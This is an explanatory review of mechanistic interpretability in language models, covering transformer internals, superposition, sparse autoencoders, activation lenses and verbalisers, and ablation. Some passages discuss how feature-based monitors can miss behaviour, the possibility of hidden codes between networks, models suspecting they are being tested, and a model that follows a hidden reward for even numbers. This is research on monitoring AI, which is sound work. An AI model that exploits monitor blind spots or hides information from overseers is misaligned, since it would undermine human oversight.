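# Mechanistic interpretability of language models and its place in a science of deep learning

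## What mechanistic interpretability is and where it came from

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Researchers form a hypothesis about what a part does, change that part while the network runs, and check whether the output changes as they predicted. Most of this work now concerns language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

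The field exists because nobody designs such a network in detail. Engineers write a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the network does its task well, but nothing in the process explains what those numbers do. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes how researchers can measure every quantity in the network exactly, rerun any experiment with identical results and change any number at any moment, which no biologist can do with a cell, yet in most cases still cannot say how the network arrives at its answers.

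### Inside a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a fragment of a word; common words usually make one token and rare names several. Suppose a story mentions a harbour pilot named Quillon Frate, and a page later the text reaches "Quillon" again. A decent language model will now give "Frate" a high probability, even if the name appears nowhere in the text it learned from. (For simplicity, let each half of the name be one token.)

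Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, an architecture that dates from 2017. A transformer begins by looking up a vector, typically a list of some thousands of numbers, for each token. That vector starts off the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer makes two additions, one from its attention heads and one from its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Write $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and leave out a rescaling step, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, do in their survey of the field. Then

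$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

and after $L$ layers the stream equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right).$$

This sum makes transformers comparatively easy to analyze piece by piece. A researcher can estimate how much each term contributes to the prediction, delete a term, or replace it with the corresponding term from a different input. Deleting a term also changes the ones after it, because later layers use the outputs of earlier ones. The model multiplies the final vector at the last position by another matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores to probabilities.

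Attention heads are the parts that move information between positions. At the second "Quillon", position $t$, a head computes a query vector $q_t$; at that position and every earlier one, $t'$, it computes a key $k_{t'}$ and a value $v_{t'}$. The match between query and keys sets the attention weights,

$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right),$$

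where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors and the softmax makes the weights positive and has them add up to one. The head then adds the weighted average of the values, multiplied by an output matrix, to the stream at $t$. If nearly all the weight falls on the first "Frate", the head carries that token's identity forward and the score of "Frate" rises. For this to work, the key at the first "Frate" must already hold a trace of the word before it, which an earlier head has to supply. Researchers call the copying head an induction head.

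An MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a larger vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original size. The entries of the larger vector are the MLP's neurons. Barez and colleagues write that attention tends to route information, while MLPs tend to transform it and retrieve facts.

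The weights are the entries of all these matrices. Training sets them and further training alters them, but they stay the same whatever text comes in. The activations, such as $h_\ell$ and $q_t$, are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input. Most experiments on a finished model alter the activations.

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the token that came next. The loss is usually $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. Pre-training does this on an enormous body of general text. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen dataset or with a reward,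 for instance to turn a predictor of web pages into an assistant. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

### From single neurons to circuits

Researchers studied the internal workings of neural networks long before the term "mechanistic interpretability" existed. Barez and colleagues trace this work back to Geoffrey Hinton, who in 1986 discussed concepts spread across many units, and Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 tracked the internal states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word. Deep learning revived interest in such work. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualized what the filters of an image classifier respond to, and found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in later ones. A year later Karpathy and colleagues examined the neurons of a text-predicting network by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or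 line length. Later work found that many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things, which limits how much anyone can learn by examining them one at a time.

Meanwhile, language researchers had taken up probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations to test whether some property, such as a word's part of speech, can be read from them. Between about 2016 and 2019, this work produced a large catalogue of what networks encode and in which layers. But Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount in *Mechanistic?*, their history of the field, that without proper controls, many probing methods seemed to extract more from random vectors than from trained ones. Even a sound probe shows only that the information is present, and the network may never use it.

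In computer vision, then the centre of machine learning, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which mark each pixel of an image by how much a small change there would alter the output. By the late 2010s critics had found that some of these methods gave much the same picture even after the network's parameters had changed. In March 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI began a series of articles called the Circuits thread, aiming to describe the "mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights". A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out an identifiable computation. For example, a network trained only to label photographs had formed internal detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies, and it used them to detect cars. Olah has since confirmed that he coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this kind of analysis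 from saliency maps.

Several of these researchers moved to Anthropic, and in 2021 the programme turned to transformers. Elhage and colleagues there compared the task to that of a programmer who recovers readable source code from a compiled program. Induction heads followed in 2022. By mid-2024 sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features, were working on models with billions of weights. (A feature is a unit of information that a network represents, and researchers usually model it as a direction in the space of activations.)

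### Why two communities had two names

When circuits researchers turned to language models, language researchers were already studying interpretability. They had held a dedicated workshop, BlackBoxNLP, since 2018, and the main conference in computational linguistics added an interpretability track in 2020. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the circuits programme was new to computer vision, but in language its goals and methods directly continued existing work.

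The two groups did not read each other's work. Many of the newcomers came from outside language research, or even outside machine learning, because they believed that advanced AI might endanger humanity and that understanding it might help. Until mid-2023 they shared most results on forums such as LessWrong, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. The older group published at conferences the newcomers did not follow, and many of its members did not know the forums existed. This led to mistakes in crediting work. In a popular 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda attributed activation patching (replacing an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run, to measure the effect on the output) to a paper from that year, though Vig and colleagues and Geiger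 and colleagues had both used it in 2020. He classed patching as mechanistic interpretability but did not class the paper he credited that way.

Searching for the term "mechanistic interpretability" also misses relevant work. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) found 960 publications from 2024 in the Web of Science database under "interpretable machine learning", and 23 for "mechanistic interpretability" combined with "machine learning". They point out that many relevant authors never use the term, and that the database does not index forum posts. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, language researchers have increasingly adopted the word "mechanistic", partly because work with that label now attracts grants and students.

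### What counts as mechanistic

By 2024 the term "mechanistic interpretability" had several meanings, and Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four. The narrow technical sense covers research that explains all or part of how a network gets from input to output by finding causal mechanisms at the level of intermediate representations. The broad technical sense covers any description of a model's internals. The narrow cultural sense covers whatever the community around Olah's programme and the safety forums produces, and the broad cultural sense covers all of AI interpretability.

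Barez and colleagues stay close to the narrow technical sense, with two criteria. Mechanistic interpretability work must study model internals, such as neurons, attention heads, features or weights, and it must use interventions to support causal claims about what those internals do.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic explanations rather than mechanistic research. They require an explanation to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation covers the network itself, not the software around it, such as the rule for picking a token from the probabilities. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), defines "ontic" as referring to real entities within the model and "falsifiable" as yielding testable predictions. The causal-mechanistic requirement is the demanding one, because the explanation must give a step-by-step chain from cause to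 effect without gaps. An appendix to the preprint of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* uses the example of a heated metal rod. "All metals expand when heated" explains the rod's expansion by citing a law, whereas a causal-mechanistic explanation describes how the atoms vibrate harder, which increases their average spacing and lengthens the rod.

Three common tools show where these definitions differ: a probe that uses the model's activations to detect whether a text is in French, a steering vector (a direction that a researcher adds to the activations to push the model towards, say, refusing a request), and a saliency map over the words of a prompt. The authors state only some of the verdicts below; the rest follow from the wording of their definitions.

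| Definition | Probe | Steering vector | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical (Saphra and Wiegreffe) | Out: shows a correlation | In, so far as it reveals a mechanism the model uses | Out: skips the intermediate steps |
| Broad technical | In | In | Out, unless computed for internal activations |
| Narrow cultural | Depends on who did the work | Depends on who did the work | Depends on who did the work |
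| Broad cultural | In | In | In |
| Two criteria (Barez and colleagues) | Out, until someone intervenes on the direction it finds | In | Out: concerns inputs only |
| Four-part definition (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) | Out | Out by itself, useful as evidence | Out |

People disagree about whether probing counts as mechanistic. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka accept methods that only observe, and define the field as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms people can understand. They note that authors now often class probing as mechanistic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a good reason to require more than observation. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they hold that a pattern of activations represents a property only if it meets three conditions. The pattern must carry information about the property. The model must use that information, so that removing it harms performance. And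 it must be possible to make the pattern misrepresent, so that adding the information to the activations for an input without the property leads the model to treat the input as having it. A probe tests only the first condition. If the French probe succeeds but deleting the direction it found leaves the model's French intact, the probe has found real information that the model does not use.

A steering vector has the opposite weakness. Using one proves that changing the activations changes the model's behaviour, but a large enough change may put the network into a state it never reaches by itself. Steering therefore does not establish that the model normally uses that direction. Removing the direction on ordinary inputs is a better test, but it still does not explain the computation before and after that point.

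Taken literally, the demand for a chain without gaps excludes much of what is generally called mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the explanation of induction heads would fail a similar end-to-end standard, because it would also have to cover how the model recognises that a pattern is repeating and how it gets from attending to the right token to predicting it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that an explanation of training by Varma and colleagues (2023) also fails their definition, because it relies on a hypothesised "efficiency" of circuits and so is not ontic. The definition works best as a description of a finished explanation. The two criteria of Barez and colleagues better describe researchers' day-to-day work and are much easier to apply.

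### Explanatory optimism

A record of every multiplication a network performs on an input is a complete explanation of the output, in that it proves the input leads to that output, but people learn nothing from it. Researchers want an account that is short enough to follow and still matches what the network does inside. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an account behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer.

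Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is, roughly, the assumption that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise, or handle inputs they were not trained on. The strong version applies this to everything important to the system's behaviour, and the weak version to most of it. Understanding may take time, notes and good tools. The preprint of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* adds, as a rough measure of brevity, that an explanation's length should grow more slowly than the number of parameters and should not grow with the number of inputs it covers.

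The threat to this is what they call alien concepts, which are concepts a machine uses that people could never understand. Other machine concepts may be foreign to people at first but become clear with effort or a good translation. If a network's important computations relied on alien concepts, the project would stall. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no argument that the principle is true. They do argue that a network which predicts new cases well must have picked up real structure from the world, since its success would otherwise be a miracle. That gives a reason to think there is structure to find, but doesn't show that a person could understand it.

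Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) question whether human vocabulary covers the concepts machines use. Barez and colleagues cite this work and accept that some meaningful computations may have no faithful description in natural language. An optimist can answer that people learn new concepts all the time, so they may be able to understand things they do not understand yet. It is also possible that all sufficiently large networks settle on the same concepts for the same world. In that case the gap between human and machine concepts should shrink as models grow, though nobody knows how large the models would need to be.

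In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue against a related assumption, that a network has one true decomposition into parts. Sparse autoencoders find more, finer features or fewer, coarser ones depending on their settings, and researchers have no principled way to choose. Williams and colleagues disagree with the many people who treat this as a fault in the tool, pointing out that biologists study the same animal as molecules, cells and organs without asking which level is the real one. If they are right, the optimist has to settle for several overlapping explanations, each useful for some purpose. The principle survives, though I think it is uncontroversially weaker, because the target is no longer a single account.

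The weak version also depends on the word "most", which has no definition beyond the suggestion that variance explained is one measure. How much this matters depends on the use. An account that covers nine-tenths of a model's behaviour can be enough for nudging its tone, but not for guaranteeing that it will never sabotage a task, because rare behaviour would fall in the remaining tenth.

### Four questions about one behaviour

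"Why does the model write 'Frate'?" can be read as at least four different questions, and evidence that answers one may be no help in answering the others.

Researchers can study what a model does in general without access to its internals. To test whether it copies from earlier in a text, for example, they can run it on many texts with repeated names, vary the distance between the two mentions, and replace the names with random tokens. Random tokens help distinguish copying from memorization. A model that completes "To be or not to" with "be" might be copying the earlier word or recalling the line, and the output is the same either way.

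A researcher can ask how the model computes the answer. To test whether an attention head carries the pilot's surname, the researcher replaces the head's activation with its activation from a second story, in which the pilot has a different surname. If the model now writes the other surname, that head carries the name. Output tests alone cannot show how the model computes the answer because, as Barez and colleagues stress, two models with identical behaviour may use quite different computations. But Williams and colleagues point out that different algorithms tend to fail on different inputs, so a careful record of a model's errors can rule some of them out.

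Researchers may also ask how training produced an ability. They compare checkpoints to learn whether the circuit behind it formed slowly or all at once, and which parts had to be in place first, because a full diagram of the finished circuit does not show this. To test a causal explanation, they change the training run and see whether the ability still appears.

Last, someone may want to know which training data were responsible for a behaviour. Researchers try to estimate this with training-data attribution, and the most direct test of an estimate is to retrain the model without the suspected examples. For the line from Hamlet, the answer could be a manageable set of documents. For copying in general, the responsibility is probably spread widely, because repeated phrases occur throughout ordinary text and removing any one document would change almost nothing. Barez and colleagues do not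 count attribution as mechanistic, since most of its methods credit the data without examining the computation in between. They still include it in their survey because researchers increasingly combine it with mechanistic analysis, studying a model's internals for clues about where a behaviour came from and then searching the training data to check.

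## Finding what a model represents

To intervene on a model, a researcher has to choose a part to change. An attention head is a sensible choice for studying how a model copies a surname. But if the question is whether the model represents that a text is in French, the information could be spread over any of the thousands of numbers in an activation, so the researcher first needs a way to divide the activation into pieces that each mean something.

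### Why single neurons are poor units

The single neuron is the obvious unit to examine, and this sometimes works in image classifiers, where some neurons respond to curves and little else. But *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons with one clean meaning seem rare in large language models. One neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Switching off this neuron to study Korean also disturbs how the model handles citations, and a researcher who sees it active can't tell which of the four kinds of text triggered it.

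Looking at single entries of a vector also makes sense only where the architecture treats each entry separately. An MLP does this when it applies its nonlinear function to each entry, but the residual stream has no such step. An engineer could rotate every vector in the residual stream, adjust the neighbouring weights to undo the rotation, and get a model with the same outputs but completely different entries, so there is no reason to expect any single entry to mean anything.

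The case against MLP neurons has weakened recently. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that these neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of a sparse autoencoder (described below), and built a method that uses them to trace circuits. A circuit with fewer neurons is easier to study, but each of those neurons may still have more than one meaning.

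### Directions and superposition

If meaning does not sit in single entries, it may sit in directions, which are fixed weighted combinations of entries. The linear representation hypothesis holds that an activation is approximately a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i.$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $f_i(x)$ is the feature's strength on input $x$. If one direction represents French and another represents legal language, a French contract should produce an activation in which both features are strong. The strengths may depend on the text in a complicated way, since only the step from strengths to activation has to be linear.

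An early hint that models represent features as directions came from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Elhage and colleagues also argue for this from the architecture. Most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature stored along a direction in one step, by weighting its inputs to match that direction. Retrieving a feature stored in a more elaborate way would take several layers.

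Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which directions best represent every concept, from a weak version that covers only some concepts. Probes and steering vectors work for many concepts in many models, which supports the weak version. The strong version has known counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting subspaces. Some concepts would also suit another shape better. The days of the week, for instance, would fit more naturally on a circle, since Monday follows Sunday.

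Under the superposition hypothesis, models also store more features than an activation has dimensions. At most $m$ directions can be at right angles to one another in a space of $m$ dimensions, so some features' directions must overlap, and reading one feature picks up traces of others. This would explain polysemantic neurons, because there are not enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

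Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If two features each have their own neuron and both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and the features do not interfere with each other. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions. The directions must overlap, and a single decoder (a procedure that recovers feature strengths from an activation) must still be able to read every feature to within a set error. Barez and colleagues call superposition in large language models a hypothesis, and nobody has a list of a real model's features that would settle whether it occurs.

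### Three features in two dimensions

Shi and colleagues use a case small enough to work by hand. The directions of three features are unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is $\cos 120^\circ = -0.5$. A feature's strength is never negative. They read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction and applying a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

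| Active at strength 1 | Activation | Read-outs | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | $w_1$ | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | $w_1 + w_2$ | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, both errors are negative, so the ReLU removes them and the recovery is exact. When two are active, each subtracts 0.5 from the other's reading, so the read-out identifies the right features but at half their strength. When all three are active, the vectors cancel, and no decoder could distinguish this activation from one with no features active.

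When two features are active, the activation still contains enough information to recover them. Many combinations of feature strengths produce the same activation, but only the correct one uses fewer than three features. A decoder that searched for the combination with the fewest features would find it. A neuron in the next layer cannot do this search, because it can only take a weighted sum and apply its nonlinearity.

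Superposition therefore depends on features rarely being active together. If each of the three features is active on a fraction $p$ of inputs, independently of the others, then when one is active, the probability that at least one of the other two is also active is $1-(1-p)^2$. This is about 2% when $p$ is 0.01 and 75% when $p$ is 0.5.

Elhage and colleagues showed that the number of features a small network learns to store can depend on how sparse those features are. They trained networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five,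 arranged in a pentagon. The researchers say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

Real activations at least have far more room. By a result called the Welch bound, among $d$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions some pair must overlap by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}}.$$

For three vectors in a plane, the bound is 0.5, so the 120-degree arrangement is the best possible. For a million features in 4,000 dimensions, it is about 0.016. An actual arrangement may do worse than the bound, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Most features are also plausibly rare, since most texts have nothing to do with Korean or harbours, for example.

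A linear probe can score poorly on a feature that the activation contains, because two features can share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Shi and colleagues calculate that if both features are rare, a ReLU decoder recovers them almost perfectly, while the best linear decoder explains at most half of either feature's variance.

### Sparse autoencoders

In a toy network, the researcher chose the features and can look up their directions. Sparse autoencoders are the best-known attempt to recover a language model's features and their directions from activations alone. The researcher runs the model on a large body of text, records the activations at one place, such as the residual stream after a middle layer, and trains the autoencoder, a small separate network, on them.

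Its encoder converts each activation $h$ into a longer list of feature strengths,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}}).$$

If $h$ has 4,000 entries, $z$ might have 32,000, nearly all of them zero on any one input. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as $\hat h = W_{\text{out}} z + b_{\text{out}}$, which is a sum of columns of $W_{\text{out}}$, one for each active feature, plus a constant. Each column is a feature's direction, and together the columns form the dictionary. In the standard version, training minimises

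$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\right].$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sum of the strengths, with $\lambda$ setting how much sparsity matters. Without the second term, the network could use thousands of small strengths at once, and no single one would need to mean anything. Counting the active features would be a more direct penalty, but the count stays the same when a strength changes slightly, so it provides no gradient for training. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every column would halve the sum without changing the reconstruction or the number of active features. Designers prevent this by fixing each column's length at 1.

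The penalty also makes every strength come out too low. Suppose a single feature is present at strength $a$. Training then minimises $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. Newer designs avoid this. A top-k autoencoder drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150 according to Barez and colleagues. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each feature and leaves any strength above it unchanged.

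Training produces thousands of numbered, unlabelled directions. To label one, a researcher collects the passages on which it is most active and looks for what they have in common. Automated pipelines now use language models to do this. If the passages mention pilots, tugs and quays, the label might be "harbours". The label is a guess, which researchers check by testing whether it predicts where the direction is active in new text.

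Even if a label predicts a feature's activations well, the model may not use the feature. Researchers usually test this by steering. While the model generates text, they add a multiple of the feature's column to the activation, $h \rightarrow h + \alpha w_i$, and check whether the labelled concept, such as harbours, appears in the text. Barez and colleagues also want deleting the feature to remove the concept from the model's answers, and neither steering nor deletion to change much else.

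Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale of six, which helps in judging what a given experiment has established:

| Claim | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|
| Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better with the activation than without it |
| Accessibility | A stated type of decoder recovers the feature's strength to within a set error |
| Identification | The method recovers the direction itself |
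| Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when the reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to |

Steering bears on causal deployment. Low reconstruction error does not establish identification, and this is where sparse autoencoders have run into trouble.

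### Criticisms of sparse autoencoders

If the features exist in the model, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by training autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights, among other things. The resulting dictionaries were substantially different. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than 50% of features recur when the seed changes. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare or context-specific ones vary a great deal. This makes autoencoders less reliable for finding signs of sabotage, which would presumably be rare. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) treat the result as a limit on using an autoencoder as a substitute for the model.

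Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders on transformers whose weights were still random. These transformers have learned nothing, yet the autoencoders can produce features that look sensible, and the usual summary scores often don't distinguish them from a trained model's features. This may be because text is already sparse, since it contains rare words, for example, and even random layers preserve much of what makes an input distinctive. Korznikov and colleagues (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues review, instead constrained the autoencoder's directions to stay close to their random starting values. It still scored close to fully trained autoencoders on several common evaluations. A good score is therefore weak evidence that anything was learned in training.

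Other problems concern what counts as one feature. A larger dictionary tends to split a feature that a smaller one keeps whole. Sometimes this helps, as when a feature for "bank" becomes one for investment banks and one for river banks. It can also produce features that detect little more than single words. Williams and colleagues would answer that each dictionary may be right at its own level of detail.

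Absorption is a more serious problem, and it follows directly from the sparsity penalty. Suppose the token "short" is represented by two directions at right angles, one for words that start with S and one for this particular word, each at strength 1. Using both incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single column halfway between them, at strength $\sqrt 2$, gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Training favours the lower penalty, so the "starts with S" feature is inactive on "short" and on any other word whose own feature has absorbed it, and a monitor built on the "starts with S" feature would miss these words. Chanin and colleagues (2025) detect such cases by training a probe for the same property and looking for inputs on which the probe is active and the feature is not.

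Sparse autoencoders also did worse than simple baselines that take less compute on AxBench, a benchmark that compares ways of steering a model and of detecting concepts in its activations. Barez and colleagues report that autoencoders that reconstruct activations better at a given sparsity often do no better on practical tasks.

### Replies and repairs

The comparison with probes is not entirely fair, because a probe needs someone to name the concept and supply labelled examples. Barez and colleagues accept that sparse autoencoders are useful for exploring what a model represents, and that probes and other supervised methods are better once the concept is known. This defence is reasonable, but it concedes that sparse autoencoders are the worse choice for monitoring a known danger, which is one of the main things people wanted them for.

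The random-network result shows only that average scores are an unreliable way to judge a whole dictionary. Some features of trained models still clearly come from learned computation. The remedy is to run the same evaluation on a random network as a control and to test individual features by intervention.

Broad clusters of related features are more stable across random seeds than single features are. Researchers can also train several autoencoders and trust the features that recur, though this multiplies the compute required. The newer designs correct the understated feature strengths and improve reconstruction, but their features still depend on the seed. Barez and colleagues point out that few comparisons of designs check whether two designs differ more than two seeds of the same design do.

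A more drastic repair changes the language model itself. Miller and colleagues (2026) fine-tune the model together with its autoencoder and constrain the dictionary's directions to be closer to right angles with one another. The directions then overlap little, so each activation has a unique decomposition that training can recover reliably. However, the researcher then learns what the modified model represents, which may not be true of the original.

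### Turning activations into words

Researchers have to label a sparse autoencoder's features after training it, but some newer methods produce words directly. The oldest of these is the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring matrix, $W_U$, to the residual stream at an earlier layer. The method relies on directions meaning the same thing in every layer, and the lists of words it produces for early layers are mostly uninterpretable.

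Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the change between layers with what they call the Jacobian lens. Imagine nudging the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ and measuring how the final vector moves, at that position and at every later one. For small nudges the relation is a matrix of derivatives, a Jacobian. They average it over positions and over a thousand prompts,

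$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

and then score the vocabulary with

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right),$$

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step. On a single prompt, the effect of an activation depends on what that prompt happens to ask for. Averaging leaves the words that the activation tends to make the model say across many contexts. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five while introspecting, the top of the list included "halfway" and "done", which appear neither in the prompt nor in the answer.

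To check such a reading, the researchers measure how much of the activation lies along the directions for two words, exchange the two amounts, leave everything else unchanged and observe the output. If the model uses "France" to work out a capital, exchanging it with another country should change the capital. Anthropic reports in a companion post that these representations causally affect performance, and that the same representation of "France" is used for questions about its capital, currency and continent. When researchers blocked this whole class of representations, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but did much worse at complex reasoning.

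In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token. Its output is noisy for roughly the first third of the layers, and the lens misses most of a model's features. The absence of "fake" or "test" from the list is therefore poor evidence that the model does not represent the situation as a test.

Activation verbalisers write whole paragraphs. The version by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, is an autoencoder whose middle layer is English text. It starts from two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a token and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor sees only the description and has to produce the original activation, and training minimises

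$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2,$$

where AR is the reconstructor. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the smaller the error. Because untrained copies produce nonsense, both first practise on summaries of ordinary text, which already lets them account for 30 to 40% of the variance in activations. Full training raises this to between 60 and 80%.

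That loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even to mean what it appears to mean. The two networks could in principle learn a private code that hides information in word order or punctuation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French before reconstruction. The variance explained fell only slightly, so the plain meaning seems to carry most of the information.

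The researchers also test descriptions by steering. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description to replace every element of the rabbit rhyme with a mouse equivalent, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The steering worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

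Adding anything related to mice might make a model write "mouse", so a second experiment is more convincing. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference. This produced odd answers much more often than steering with a random direction of the same kind, although the edit did not say that an odd number was the right answer.

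The main weakness of the descriptions is that they often include false details that are nowhere in the text, and the rate stays about the same throughout training. General themes are more reliable than names or quotations, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Deleting true claims harms reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference is too noisy to tell them apart in a single passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use descriptions as a source of hypotheses. When an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, the descriptions kept referring to a user whose native language was Russian, so the team looked for and found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

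Some claims can't be checked against any text, such as the claim that the model suspects it is being tested. For this one, the team checked whether the claim appeared when it should. It appeared more often in safety and capability tests than in real use, and less often after the team made the tests more realistic. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

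It is less clear how much verbalisers add to reading the transcript. Barez and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2026), who showed that standard benchmarks for such methods can be solved without access to the model's internals. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues (2026), who found that AI agents given activation-reading tools predicted a model's behaviour under changed conditions no better than agents given only the transcript. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked agents to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did, agents with a verbaliser did better than the baselines, even without the training data that produced the behaviour. The tasks differ, and a transcript is presumably least informative when the model never writes down the reason for its behaviour.

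## Tracing how a model computes an answer

Researchers can know that a model represents the name "Mary" without knowing how it comes to write that name at a particular point in a sentence. To find out, they have to work out which parts of the model pass information to which others. Most of their methods involve changing one part while the model runs and measuring how the answer changes.

### Ablation and activation patching

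The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 Small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, usually scores "Mary" higher than "John". Researchers can conveniently measure the gap by subtracting the score for "John" from the score for "Mary" before the model converts scores to probabilities. If the difference is 3, the model gives "Mary" about 20 times the probability of "John", since $e^3 \approx 20$.

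Ablation means removing a part of the model and measuring how far this difference falls. The simplest way to remove an attention head is to set its output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on the head's average output as a constant, so deleting it can cause damage unrelated to names. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results from zero ablation and switched to mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. Their reference prompts had the same sentence structure as the original prompts but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". This average keeps the information that a name belongs in a given place, but removes which name it is and whether it occurs twice. An average over the original prompts would have kept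 the information about repetition, because they all repeat a name.

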